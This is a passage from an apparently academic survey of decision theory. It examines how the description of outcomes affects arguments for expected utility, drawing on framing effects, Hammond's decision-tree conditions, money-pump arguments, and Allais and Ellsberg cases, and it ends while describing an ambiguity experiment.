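Mamou supports the division with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. Most subjects prefer saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But they also prefer a one-in-three chance that nobody dies to the certainty that 400 people die. The two choices are the same if only the numbers matter. To call the subjects inconsistent, a critic must assume that "saved" and "not dead" mean the same to them. Mamou wants to keep that assumption separate from the axioms, so that a critic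 can tell whether the problem is the subjects' decision or the way the outcomes were described.

Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory might seem to avoid the problem, because it gives the same answer however finely one divides up the possibilities. Suppose staying at home is worth 4 to Maurice if it isn't cowardly and 1 if it is, while Rome is worth 3 and mountaineering 2. If the probability that staying at home would be cowardly is p, then plain "home" is worth

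4(1 − p) + 1 · p = 4 − 3p.

Home comes above Rome if p is below 1/3, and below mountaineering if p is above 2/3. But once Maurice knows what the alternative is, p is either 0 or 1, and he makes the same three choices as before. Mamou considers the reply that Maurice should take "home" at face value, as possibly cowardly and possibly not. Mamou answers that doing so might show that Maurice had understood the offer, but rationality doesn't require it. Maurice is like the woman whom an acquaintance invites to tea, because the other option changes what he believes about accepting.

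Filipović accepts that this prevents people from redescribing outcomes whenever it suits them. But it doesn't exclude Herb, who can say that the pairings have always mattered to him. If a separate theory of representation did exclude him, the exclusion would come entirely from that theory. Mamou concedes that an opponent could raise Broome's argument again at this earlier stage. The Humean may have an answer there too, because what a person cares about is a matter of fact, and a description can misstate it without any desire being irrational.

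### Criticising the desire

Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, would allow every redescription. Under Broome's rule, if rationality requires indifference between x and y, they count as the same outcome and must have the same utility. Someone who irrationally prefers x and pays to get it therefore violates expected utility theory. Schwarz replies that she is doing exactly what she should, given what she wants, and that any fault is in her desire. He makes the same objection to Johan Gustafsson's rule, which treats outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting them for certain.

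This seems right about the first version of Broome's rule. Under the second version, x and y already count as different outcomes and the preference is open to criticism, so Schwarz and Broome may disagree less than they seem to.

Schwarz thinks much of the wider dispute is verbal too. Economists want to predict what people will buy, so they assume that utility depends on material goods and test that assumption. Philosophers want a general account of how to pursue goals, whatever they are. For any behaviour, one can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way, so Schwarz expects the general account to fit all behaviour.

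His position is coherent, but it changes how anyone could criticise Ana. A critic who accepts it can't conclude that she made a mistake just because she planned to study and then went to a party. The critic has to show that she acted against her desires or that her desires were unreasonable, and expected utility theory has no criterion for unreasonable desires.

### Testing the explanation

Baccelli and Mongin think that rules of individuation address the wrong problem. A rule may approve a distinction that the theorist has applied to only some outcomes, that makes the axiom hold vacuously, and that nobody has connected with existing theory. They would instead judge each redescription by trying to develop it into a proper theory. By this test, the redescription of the polite guest's choices succeeds only in part, and the redescription of the choices in Allais's paradox fails.

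Ellsberg's choices come closest to passing. In this version, the urn contains one red ball and two others, each either black or yellow, with yellow replacing green. The redescription separates the agent's uncertainty about which balls are in the urn from uncertainty about which one is drawn. Numbering the balls gives four possible urns, two of which contain one black and one yellow ball.

Suppose each ball is equally likely to come out and each urn is equally likely. A second-order expected utility maximiser works out her chance of winning with each urn, applies a curved function to it and then averages over the urns. With square roots as the function, the bets compare as follows:

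| Bet | Chance if both are black | Chance if one is black and one yellow | Chance if both are yellow | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.58 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.82 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 |

An agent with Ellsberg's preferences can obey the sure-thing principle if the states are urns and the outcomes are chances of winning. Baccelli and Mongin attribute this to revising the whole problem, including the states and the principle itself, rather than the outcomes alone.

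Their test is a good way to judge an explanation, but it doesn't establish whether the explanation is true of a particular person. Even an excellent theory of shame wouldn't show that Maurice is ashamed and not merely confused, so a theorist still has to ask Dreier's question.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List's framework in *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence* (2016) helps with both tasks. They describe each option by its properties in the context where the agent faces it. Some properties belong to the option alone, some to the context and some to the relation between them. Being cowardly is relational, because staying at home has that property only when something like mountaineering is available. A model specifies which properties motivate the agent in each context and gives a single ranking of combinations of properties.

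Maurice could rank an option with none of his three bad properties first, then a boring one, then a frightening one and finally a cowardly one. This ranking explains his three choices and predicts new ones. If all three holidays are available, staying at home is cowardly again, so he should go to Rome. If he has to choose between staying at home and a caving trip as frightening as mountaineering, he should go caving. Neither prediction follows from the label "home when the alternative is mountaineering".

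Dietrich and List also allow the context to change which properties motivate the agent. A theorist who could vary the motivating properties freely, or invent a property for every pair of options, could again fit any choices. The framework can rule out some choices only if the theorist fixes the properties and their influence before he sees the choices he wants to explain.

### Keeping outcomes coarse

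Some theorists have tried to limit more directly what can distinguish two outcomes. According to Faria, Allais would allow only money prizes, Machina only what an observer could physically detect, and Sen anything in the world outside the mind. Faria finds all three limits too strict but doesn't want to include every concern in the outcomes either. The alternative is to keep outcomes coarse and make the model of choice more detailed.

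Faria's argument is strongest for what Buchak calls global properties, which belong to an act as a whole. Anna can go to an outdoor music festival, where she may get cold, or an indoor film festival, where she will be warm whatever the weather. She prefers music but chooses the film festival because it involves no uncertainty. That certainty is not a property of any single outcome, since it depends on what would have happened in other weather.

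Broome replies that people can feel anxious or secure in each state separately. He also thinks outcomes can have properties that concern what might have happened. For example, a ship that rots at the bottom of the sea without ever burning was still flammable. Faria notes that Broome later stopped treating fairness as part of the outcome in Diamond's case.

Faria also argues that utility should represent what people value, so a difference between someone who likes certainty and someone who doesn't belongs in the utility function, not in the outcomes. But the two people can give different utilities to "a million, for certain", so describing outcomes in detail needn't hide the difference. Faria's more serious worry is about prediction. A theorist who knows that Anna likes certainty can predict other choices she will make, but loses that advantage if he just gives each outcome a new label. Faria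 doesn't reject individuation in every case, and recommends different models for different kinds of decision.

Filipović goes further and rejects fine descriptions altogether. If the agent's own interests determine which outcomes are different, they also determine how she ranks them, so her preferences will hardly ever count as inconsistent. If someone else distinguishes the outcomes, that person needs a theory of which concerns are legitimate, and that theory will vary with the setting, as standards of cowardice do. Filipović would therefore identify outcomes by what a person can choose, exchange and end up with, regardless of the other options. Home is then a single outcome, so Maurice's preferences are intransitive. On this view they may still be rational, and transitivity is no longer a universal requirement.

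Filipović suggests that if Maurice finds all the holidays acceptable, he can take the first one on offer. This resembles Herbert Simon's satisficing, in which people look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. It stops Maurice from switching endlessly between holidays, but it does so by ignoring his preferences. If someone offers him Rome first and home second, he goes to Rome, although he would rather stay at home.

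The coarse rule also handles Herb's case more easily than Ana's. Filipović allows outcomes to include some history. Stolen $100 can differ from $100 received as a gift, because a person can have either one regardless of what the alternatives were. A party after a broken plan may also count as a distinct outcome, since Ana could have made and broken the same plan regardless of what else was on offer that Friday.

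## What happens to the arguments for expected utility from decision trees and money pumps

Filipović thinks Maurice can rationally keep his circular preferences, so pointing out that they violate an axiom won't be persuasive. A better argument would show that such preferences cause trouble when someone acts on them. In 1988 Hammond derived the axioms of expected utility theory from conditions on how an agent behaves in decision trees. In a money-pump argument, the agent makes a series of trades and ends up paying for something she could have kept for free. Both kinds of argument depend on what an outcome may include.

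### Hammond's conditions

Hammond starts with a rule of behaviour that specifies the acceptable options at every choice point of every tree. The rule may accept several options, but it must always accept at least one. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates the argument with three conditions:

1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule covers every logically possible finite tree whose branches end in the given outcomes.
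2. **Consistency.** This is subtree separability: at any choice point, the rule treats what lies ahead as a tree of its own.
3. **Consequentialism.** If two trees make the same prospects attainable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same prospects in both, whatever the shape of the trees. This does the work of reduction, so "reduction" will serve as its name here.

Hammond regards the second condition as almost a tautology. Once the agent reaches a choice point, she faces only the rest of the tree, so an earlier recommendation about that point does not bind her. In *Rationality in Economics*, Hammond adds that even the naive addict satisfies this condition. The addict's plans change, but he takes the drug at the later point whether or not anyone counts that point as part of a larger tree. He violates reduction, because he would choose differently if he could make all his choices in one step.

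### From the conditions to the sure-thing principle

The conditions rule out Maurice's cycle. Suppose he stays at home when he can choose among all three holidays at once. Now suppose he first accepts or refuses Rome and, if he refuses, chooses between home and the mountains. The same holidays are attainable, so by reduction he must again end up at home. But by consistency he must make the second choice as he would if only home and the mountains were ever on offer, so he goes mountaineering. The same argument works if he picks Rome or the mountains from the three.

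The sure-thing principle follows in a similar way. Let X, Y and Z be any prospects and E any event.

1. Build a tree in which the agent gets Z if E doesn't happen and chooses between X and Y if it does. The rule must cover this tree.
2. Her two plans amount to "X if E, otherwise Z" and "Y if E, otherwise Z". By reduction, she chooses X in the tree exactly when she would choose the first of these in a one-off choice.
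3. By consistency, she chooses between X and Y in the tree as she would if E had happened and those were her only options, with no Z in the background.
4. Her preference between the two one-off prospects therefore depends only on how she compares X with Y given E. Replacing Z with something else can't change it.

If E has a known probability p, the same steps give the independence axiom for the mixtures pX + (1 − p)Z and pY + (1 − p)Z.

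The probability p must be positive. If p were 0, the two mixtures would both be Z, and the agent would have to be indifferent between every X and every Y. Hammond usually avoids this absurd result by pruning branches that have no chance of occurring. He also needs a continuity condition to get from independence to expected utility. Without it, the agent could maximise her chance of the best outcome and consider the others only to break ties, and no utility function would represent her preferences.

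The requirement that the rule always accept something also matters. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, gives a machine-written summary of the 1988 paper and reports that Hammond called the summary very good. In the discussion below it, Anthony DiGiovanni doubts the theorem shows that people should have complete preferences when they deliberate, and Grilo agrees. The theorem treats two options as equally good if the rule accepts both, but someone who couldn't compare them and picked arbitrarily would behave the same way.

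### What Hammond counts as a consequence

Hammond allows a consequence to include a great deal. If someone recalls an earlier resolution as a reason to act, Hammond would include the resolution, and whether she kept it, in the history that makes up the consequence. According to Grilo's summary, he would also include regret, sunk costs and even the process of deciding if they ought to affect the decision. Hammond accepts Bernard Williams's point that defining consequences this broadly turns the doctrine into a tautology. He says the doctrine acquires meaning only when applied to a specific domain of consequences, and he would rather people argued about what belongs in that domain.

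This is candid, but it makes most of the dispute about the choice of domain. Reduction applies only to pairs of trees in which the same prospects are attainable, and adding detail to the outcomes leaves fewer such pairs. If outcomes record the whole tree, reduction becomes trivial, as subtree separability did.

Rich outcomes also rule out trees that Hammond's proof needs. A tree can end in "tea, having turned down cocaine" only if it includes an earlier offer of cocaine. Savage's theorem has the same difficulty because it requires the mother to rank impossible acts. Hammond wants a complete theory to cover hypothetical problems as well as real ones, but a tree that contradicts the descriptions of its own outcomes isn't even hypothetically possible.

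With coarse outcomes, the conditions do rule out some behaviour, and people can reasonably reject them. The sophisticated Ana rejects reduction and the resolute Ana rejects consistency. Hammond argues against responses like the resolute Ana's, using a different case. Someone choosing for two people rejects an option only if another available option is better for both. There are four options: a is better than c for both people, b is better than d for both, and the two people disagree about every other pair. The first choice leads either to a choice between a and d or to one between b and c. If the chooser faces a and d, b is gone and nothing rules out d, so she has to remember b to avoid d. Hammond then asks whether she might have passed over something even earlier that was better for both than a. If forgone options matter, the tree in front of her may not describe her whole problem.

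Machina's mother can't work out what to do from the remaining options alone. She also has to remember that she tossed a coin. This is a real drawback of caring about history, but it doesn't seem decisive, because there is nothing incoherent about having to remember.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, starts instead from the idea that a rational agent avoids consequences she could have predicted to be a mistake. He borrows an example from Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference seems trifling, but would never spend that much on a radio if he already had the car. Hammond distinguishes this kind of regret from the feeling that Loomes and Sugden add to outcomes, and he again derives transitivity, independence and a sure-thing principle. The distinction is useful, but the problem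 of description remains, because buying the radio is a mistake only if getting it with the car is no better for the man than getting it later.

### The Allais choices spread over time

Allais's choices show how much depends on the description. In this version, which goes back to Machina, the agent first learns whether the winning ticket is one of the eleven on which the lotteries differ:

| | If one of tickets 12–100 wins | If one of tickets 1–11 wins |
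| --- | --- | --- |
| First tree | she gets $1 million | she chooses $1 million for certain or a 10/11 chance of $5 million |
| Second tree | she gets nothing | she has the same choice |

In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, Johanna Thoma describes an agent, Frieda, who in one-off choices prefers lottery A (a certain $1 million) to B, and D (a 10% chance of $5 million) to C (an 11% chance of $1 million). When she reaches the choice in either tree, she prefers the certain million. This gives her A in the first tree, as she wanted, but C in the second, although at the start she preferred D. Reduction requires her to take the million in the first tree and gamble in the second, but consistency requires her to make the same choice in both. She can't satisfy both conditions without changing her preferences.

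Suppose now that she would also hate to end up with nothing after refusing a certain million, and that this lowers the utility of that outcome by 2. With the earlier utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2 for the three prizes, gambling at the later point is worth

10/11 · 1.2 − 1/11 · 2 ≈ 0.91,

so she takes the million in both trees. In the one-off choice between C and D, nobody offers her a certain million, so D is worth 0.12 and C is worth 0.11, and she takes D. She breaks none of Hammond's conditions. Gambling in the second tree is no longer the same prospect as D, since anyone who gambles there and loses has refused a certain million. Reduction therefore doesn't require her to treat them alike.

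This Frieda maximises expected utility at every point. Thoma is more interested in a Frieda who cares only about money and still has Allais's preferences. The second Frieda can't appeal to regret to defend her preferences, so a critic has to explain what is wrong with them.

### Which preferences give an agent her ends

The usual answer is that Frieda does badly by her own standards. Thoma asks which of her attitudes determine those standards and considers three answers.

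| What Frieda's ends depend on | What this supports | What it leaves without support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her preferences over prospects still open | sophisticated choice | reduction |
| Her preferences over prospects open at the start | reduction | sophisticated choice |
| Her attitudes to outcomes alone | avoiding options that are worse in every state | both |

If her ends come from the prospects still open, she should take the million when she reaches the choice in the second tree. She wanted D at the start and still ranks it above C, but D is no longer available, so ending up with C doesn't frustrate any end she now has.

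If her ends come from the prospects open to her at the start, she should gamble, because gambling makes it true that she faced D all along. This resembles Machina's view that an agent has consumed the risks she has borne. It supports reduction, but it requires her to choose against her preference between the options in front of her, so sophisticated choice loses its support.

Hammond needs both conditions at once to show that Frieda is irrational. Thoma replies that even if both sets of preferences matter, Frieda has reason only to find a compromise between them, because having conflicting ends doesn't oblige anyone to give one up.

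The first two answers also face the problem that if attitudes to prospects can be ends in themselves, they can justify almost anything. Someone who badly wants to know what is coming might choose a safe option that is worse however things turn out. Thoma also imagines tossing a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy. You could add extra candy for free if the friend on your left wins, but you refuse because the two chances would then be unequal. Both choices violate state dominance, which even most critics of expected utility theory accept. Thoma has a similar worry about Bradley and Stefánsson's view that chances have value of their own. If chances do, instrumental rationality does not guarantee that a higher chance of something good is better than a lower one.

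So Thoma recommends that anyone who hopes to defend general principles of choice should count only attitudes to outcomes as ends. State dominance then makes sense, because someone who violates it gets a worse outcome whatever happens. But attitudes to outcomes alone don't determine how much risk to take. Suppose the Cookie Monster wants only cookies, and can give up 40 for an even chance of 100. Thoma sees nothing irrational in accepting or refusing, though giving up 99 for the same chance would be too much. If both choices are permissible, instrumental rationality can't require people to follow whichever preferences between gambles they happen to have, so it doesn't require reduction or sophisticated choice.

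A defender of expected utility could object that the Cookie Monster's desires must determine whether 40 cookies for certain are worth more than the gamble. But that assumes that averaging utilities is the right way to value the gamble, which is the point in dispute.

Perea draws a related distinction for games in which players move in turn. One version of consequentialism requires that a utility function on consequences yield the player's preferences, while another restricts the preferences directly. The first implies the second, but Perea gives a counterexample to the converse and works out when the two are equivalent. The money-loving Frieda illustrates a similar gap outside games. She compares lotteries only by their prizes and chances, but her choices don't maximise the expectation of any utility function for money. Someone can therefore care only about consequences without maximising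 expected utility.

### Paying to be bound

A stronger objection to Frieda arises if, before the draw in the second tree, she can pay a small fee to commit herself to the gamble. If she is sophisticated, she predicts that she would otherwise take the million and end up with C. She prefers D, even with the fee deducted, so she pays. Whichever ticket wins, she has less money than if she had gambled without paying the fee.

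Thoma credits the philosopher Katie Steele with noticing, in a 2010 paper, that this result is stronger than the one Hammond relied on, which was that the agent gets a prospect she ranked lower at the start. Frieda also ends up poorer in every state than she would have by another course of action open to her, so she does badly even if only outcomes matter.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld replies that the better course was never available to a sophisticated Frieda, because she knew she wouldn't gamble when the time came. Steele's reformulation of the argument answers this by placing the fault in her preferences. Gustafsson (2022) gives the same reply in *Money-Pump Arguments* and says that paying may well be rational given what the agent will do later. The better plan is unavailable only because of how her preferences fit together, and the argument is a criticism of that structure.

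Thoma agrees that something has gone wrong but denies that Frieda has to adopt preferences that satisfy the sure-thing principle. She could decline to pay and then either gamble, as a resolute agent would, or take the million, which gives her C without a fee. Either way she acts against one of her preferences between prospects, but that needn't be irrational if those preferences aren't her ends. The ordinary temptation cases are harder, because Ana would have to act against her Friday preference between outcomes.

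The two sides disagree mainly about whether choosing against one's preferences can be rational, which Steele doubts. Anyone who shares this doubt has a strong case against Frieda, because Frieda would stop paying only if her preferences changed. Thoma's reply is convincing if preferences between gambles are just rough guides to getting what one wants, but less convincing if they already take into account everything the agent cares about.

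The Frieda who hates refusing a certain million doesn't suffer a sure loss. If she binds herself, nobody offers her the million later, so she can't regret refusing it. D is worth 0.12 to her and her other plan 0.11, so she still gains if the fee lowers her utility by less than 0.01. The free gamble isn't better in every state, because if ticket 11 wins, it leaves her with nothing and with the regret.

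### How a sure loss becomes a purchase

Gustafsson opens with the first published money pump, from 1955. A university dean has offered someone a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. For the same reason, she prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, since it pays much more. The dean lets her move from full to assistant, then to associate, then back to full, for $20 each time. She ends up with the original offer and $60 less.

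If the outcomes are described more richly, she gets something for the money she pays the dean. Suppose the three jobs are equally good in themselves, but each move to a job that compares well with the last one gives her satisfaction worth $30. Three moves are worth $90 to her and cost $60, so she comes out $30 ahead and would happily repeat the cycle. She ends up as a full professor again, but this outcome differs from the one she started with because it includes three moves.

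Hammond himself has doubts about money pumps. In *Rationality in Economics*, he points out that the agent may become less willing to pay as she gets poorer, so the dean might collect a few fees but is unlikely to ruin her. Gustafsson answers that it is enough for the argument if she pays any amount, however small, for what she could have kept for free.

A more serious weakness is that she can look ahead. If she knows the dean's whole scheme, she predicts that taking the associate post will lead her back to the full professorship with less money. She therefore stops after the first trade, with an assistant post that she prefers to her original offer. Gustafsson's improved version puts the payment first:

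1. She can pay $20 to keep the full professorship and receive no more offers.
2. If she refuses, she can take the associate post, which ends the matter.
3. If she refuses that too, she can take the assistant post or keep the full professorship for free.

At the last step she would take the assistant post. At the second step she would therefore take the associate post, which she prefers to the assistant post. So her choice at the first step is between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post, and she pays the $20. She pays because she looks ahead, although looking ahead protected her from the original scheme.

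This version also helps to distinguish someone who is paying for something she values from someone who is being exploited. The woman who enjoys moving would refuse to pay $20 to stay where she is, and would wait for the assistant post. If she pays, her love of moving can't explain it, and her defender has to find another value that does.

Gustafsson builds a similar money pump for Allais's preferences. Suppose a coin toss gives Frieda lottery C on heads and B on tails. Before the toss, she can pay $1 to receive no further offers. If she refuses, she can pay $2 after the toss to swap C for D or B for A.

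| Plan | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse every offer | C | B |
| Pay before the toss | C, minus $1 | B, minus $1 |
| Wait, then swap | D, minus $2 | A, minus $2 |

Before the toss, and ignoring fees, every row gives her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. She knows she would swap after the toss, so she pays $1 to avoid paying $2, although she could have refused every offer.

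The money pump assumes that she cares only about the overall chances before the toss and only about the remaining options afterwards. If she minds losing after refusing a certain million, that regret is part of the outcome, so her choices change what she gets. Refusing every offer is free but exposes her to that regret on tails, so it no longer leaves her better off in every state than paying $1 would.

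### Gustafsson on resolve and the past

Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. This seems to let an agent who cares about a missed chance include it in the outcome. She may prefer the associate post to "the full professorship minus $20, when I could have had it for free", and so refuse to pay. Gustafsson's rule of individuation blocks this redescription if it is irrational to care about the missed chance.

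A resolute agent has another way out, since she can plan to refuse every offer and then do so. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how she might manage this and rejects them all:

| How she keeps to the plan | Gustafsson's objection |
| --- | --- |
| She acts against her preference | If her preference already covers everything she cares about, this is irrational |
| She revises her preferences to fit the plan | Then her original preferences were at fault |
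| She becomes unable to deviate | Making a plan doesn't remove abilities, and if it did, the tree would have to show this as an extra option |
| She has a higher-order preference for steadfastness | This belongs among her ordinary preferences |
| She values keeping to plans, and outcomes record whether she does | It is irrational to care about this for its own sake |
| She keeps to the plan unless she prefers to deviate | In the improved pump, she does prefer to deviate |

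The objection to revising preferences is persuasive. If an agent avoids the money pump only by giving up her cyclic preferences, the argument against those preferences has succeeded. The objection doesn't apply so easily to McClennen, for whom a plan helps to determine what the agent prefers in the first place.

The fifth row matters most. Gustafsson argues that when the agent reaches the last step, her reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply, and having adopted it isn't itself a reason to follow it. He gives a similar answer to someone who just hates being pumped. By the time she pays for what she could once have had for free, the lost opportunity is a sunk cost. In the improved pump, she knows at the first step that she won't keep the job for free, so he thinks she should already treat that opportunity as lost.

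Gustafsson accepts that history can matter to the value of an outcome. Machina's mother, he agrees, can rationally prefer a treat won fairly to one given unfairly, so these count as different outcomes. But he rules out caring about one's own plans and wasted opportunities for their own sake. Kelly, Nozick and Kauppinen would each dispute some part of that. Siding with Gustafsson seems reasonable when the only point of a preference is to avoid being money-pumped, but even someone who does so has to rely on a judgment about what is worth caring about.

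Gustafsson acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory. It also changes what a money pump can prove. The pump was supposed to show the dean's victim that her preferences defeat her own purposes, whatever those are. If one of her purposes is never to pay for what she could have had for free, the argument works on her only after someone has persuaded her that this purpose is irrational. A moderate Humean can't tell her that it is, for the reasons Broome gave.

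Thoma's *Advice for the Steady* (2017) offers a less demanding defence of the axioms. She thinks the argument against being pumped has to appeal to basic desires for features of outcomes, such as money, rather than to preferences between whole outcomes. By that standard, being pumped is often irrational, but an agent can avoid it by acting against a preference at the right moment or by temporarily changing it. Both methods make her choices less stable. An agent who wants her dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations therefore has a reason to give up her cyclic preferences, and Thoma argues that the same desire supports the sure-thing principle. Maurice may have no such desire, since he doesn't mind that his view of staying at home changes with the alternative.

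## Models in which history matters but some behaviour is still ruled out

Maurice's view of staying at home depends on what else he could do, but it may do so in a regular way. Someone's preferences may also depend on her past in a regular way. If a theorist specifies the form of this dependence in advance, the model will rule out some choices, even though it violates subtree separability.

### A memory of one day

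Suppose Ana spends every evening either studying or at a party. How much an evening is worth to her depends only on what she does that evening and what she did the evening before. If cₜ is her choice on day t, a run of evenings is worth

U = v(c₀, c₁) + v(c₁, c₂) + v(c₂, c₃) + …

She might like variety, for example:

| Last night | Value of studying tonight | Value of a party tonight |
| --- | --- | --- |
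| Studied | 2 | 4 |
| Party | 5 | 1 |

On Wednesday, the last evening, Ana goes to a party if she studied on Tuesday and studies if she went to a party on Tuesday. With coarse outcomes, this violates subtree separability because her options on Wednesday are the same in both cases. She still carries out her plans because U never changes.

Suppose Ana studies on Monday and goes to a party on Tuesday in one week, and goes to parties on both evenings in another. On Wednesday she has the same options in both weeks, and her last choice was the same. Monday's choice affects only the first two terms of the sum, which she can't change by Wednesday. The remaining term, v(party, c₃), is the same in both weeks. So if she strictly prefers studying on Wednesday in one week, she must also study on Wednesday in the other, and no numbers in the table can explain her going to a party instead. The argument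 also works when more evenings remain, because Monday's choice doesn't appear in any later term.

There are four possible histories of Monday and Tuesday, so with two options on Wednesday there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of choice. With strict preferences, subtree separability allows two of them and a one-day memory allows four. A utility function over whole histories allows all sixteen.

A defender could reply that Ana remembers two days. That would also allow all sixteen patterns on Wednesday, but observing her for more days could refute it. If he assumes a longer memory each time her choices contradict the current assumption, he will end up describing outcomes by whole histories again.

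### No disappointment without a loss

Gul and Lantto limit the influence of history in another way, by requiring an agent's original best prospect to stay among her best choices unless she has lost it or gained new options. Machina's mother couldn't satisfy this condition. They prove that the condition is equivalent to betweenness for an agent who applies one continuous ranking of lotteries in every tree and always prefers better chances of more money. Betweenness means that someone who is indifferent between two lotteries must also be indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two.

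Betweenness is weaker than the independence axiom, and it allows Allais's choices. Suppose an agent gives winning nothing three times its normal weight, and values a lottery at

V = Σ w(x)p(x)u(x) / Σ w(x)p(x),

where w is 3 for winning nothing and 1 for the other prizes. With the earlier utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2, lottery A is worth 1 and B about 0.990, while C is worth about 0.040 and D about 0.043. She takes A and D. If two lotteries have the same weighted average, so does every mixture of them, so betweenness holds.

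Buchak's theory with r(p) = p^1.5 also yields Allais's choices, but it violates betweenness. An agent with that r is indifferent between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 88.6% chance of $5 million, since both are worth 1 to her, but a coin toss between the two is worth only about 0.974. Suppose she can either take the million now or toss a coin, where tails gives her the gamble and heads lets her choose between the gamble and the million. Tossing is as good as taking the million only if she would choose the gamble on heads. So after heads she has to reject a million that was among her best options at the start, which violates Gul and Lantto's condition.

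Another equivalent condition concerns plans for different contingencies. Suppose a commuter has two equally good plans: drive if it rains and cycle if it's sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it's sunny. Then a plan to drive if it rains and walk if it's sunny must be just as good as either.

Gul and Lantto also show that their agent maximises expected utility with a utility function that may differ from tree to tree. They limit a theorist's freedom to pick each function after seeing the choice by assuming that one ranking of lotteries fits the agent's choices in every tree.

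### When the agent finds out

People may care about when they learn the result of a gamble, even if they can't act on the news. Kreps and Porteus (1978) modelled such preferences in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) distinguish this purely psychological preference from the practical value of learning about one's income early, which can help with planning.

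In a simple version with two dates, the agent values a lottery at Σ p(x)·φ(u(x)) if the draw is early, and at φ(Σ p(x)·u(x)) if it is late. The prize arrives on the same day either way. If φ is the square root, a coin toss between nothing and $1 million is worth 0.5 if the draw is early and about 0.71 if it is late, so she would rather wait to find out. She violates reduction, because the two lotteries offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. The Allais lotteries compare as follows:

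| Lottery | Early draw | Late draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.9995 | 1.005 |
| C | 0.1100 | 0.332 |
| D | 0.1095 | 0.346 |

She takes A and C if all the draws are early, and B and D if they are all late. The model rules out her taking A and D when all the results come at the same time, because at any one date she obeys the independence axiom. She can take A over B in an early draw and D over C in a late one, but then she must also take C over D in an early draw and B over A in a late one, so her choices could show that the explanation is wrong.

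The model also keeps dynamic consistency. In *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, Kubler, Selden and Wei (2019) study a rival model in which the timing of news doesn't matter. They derive conditions under which naive, sophisticated and resolute investors all make the same choices. If those conditions fail, an observer may be able to tell the three types apart by what they save and buy.

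### Choosing under a norm

Sen's polite guest cares about which other slices are on the plate. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura 2008), the working version of the 2009 paper that Baccelli and Mongin discuss, represents a norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the norm forbids on that menu. For example, a norm against taking the last apple forbids taking an apple when only one is left. The agent's choices are rational under the norm if some preference relation explains them, meaning that from each menu she is willing to choose exactly those permitted options that are at least as good as every other permitted option.

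Suppose the norm is never to take the last fruit of any kind. From a bowl with two apples and two oranges, a guest takes an apple and would not have taken an orange. Someone then adds a single pear. The norm forbids taking the pear, so her permitted options are the same as before. If she now takes an orange, her choices contradict the model. Bossert and Suzumura also consider stronger versions in which the preference relation must be consistent or transitive. These versions rule out cyclic preferences, such as preferring apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples when there is plenty of each.

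These tests depend on knowing the norm. Bossert and Suzumura require only that a norm permit something on each menu, though they don't suggest that every norm is desirable. A theorist who chooses the norm after seeing the choices can fit any behaviour by forbidding everything the agent didn't choose and saying that she is indifferent between all options. Yamamori (2013), in *Norm Based Rationalization and the uniqueness of External Norm*, asks when only one norm makes a set of choices rational. When only one does, it must be the norm built from the choices, since that norm always fits. Uniqueness therefore doesn't show that the agent follows the norm.

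A specific norm can be tested, but it also has to suit the situation. Bossert and Suzumura discuss a model by Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner in which people avoid taking a uniquely best option. The norm makes sense for slices of cake, where everyone presumably wants the largest, but less sense for a bowl with one apple and one orange, because a guest who prefers apples doesn't know whether the others do too.

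### Which tree the agent has in mind

An agent may also seem inconsistent because the theorist has misunderstood which tree she faces. Hill makes this argument about Ellsberg's choices, with the example of an investor in a start-up that is testing a drug. The investor knows that the chance of a regular performance is 1/3, but she doesn't know how the remaining 2/3 divides between good and bad. She prefers an investment that pays if the performance is good or bad to one that pays if it is regular or bad. But she also prefers one that pays only if it is regular to one that pays only if it is good.

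As with the urn, once she learns that the performance isn't bad, both comparisons become the same choice, so she seems bound to violate dynamic consistency or subtree separability.

Hill replies that this assumes she expects to hear whether the performance is bad and nothing else. She may think the company could say nothing. Her original preference then covers two later situations in which the choice is still open. She could prefer "regular or bad" after hearing that the performance isn't bad, and "good or bad" after hearing nothing. Her original preference agrees with one of these later preferences, and Hill thinks that is all dynamic consistency requires.

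Hill also proves that if she does expect only that one report, and is dynamically consistent, her beliefs can't produce Ellsberg's preferences. Her beliefs must allow every combination of two probabilities: any she considers possible for a bad performance, and any she considers possible for a regular performance given that it isn't bad. If every combination must also preserve the known 1/3 chance of a regular performance, neither probability can vary, so she can't be uncertain about the odds.

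Hill's position rules out any behaviour only if we can find out which reports the investor expects. If a critic must infer her decision tree from her preferences while assuming that she is consistent, he can never find her inconsistent. Hill offers a way to identify the expected reports from choices, and an experimenter could also tell people what they will learn.

### An experiment with coloured cards

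*Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) tested both conditions on 157 people in Rotterdam. Participants first bet on the colour of a card drawn from a bag with 33 red cards and 67 blue and yellow ones in unknown proportions. A winning bet paid €10. Another question, about bets on two colours, helped identify participants who were averse to ambiguity.

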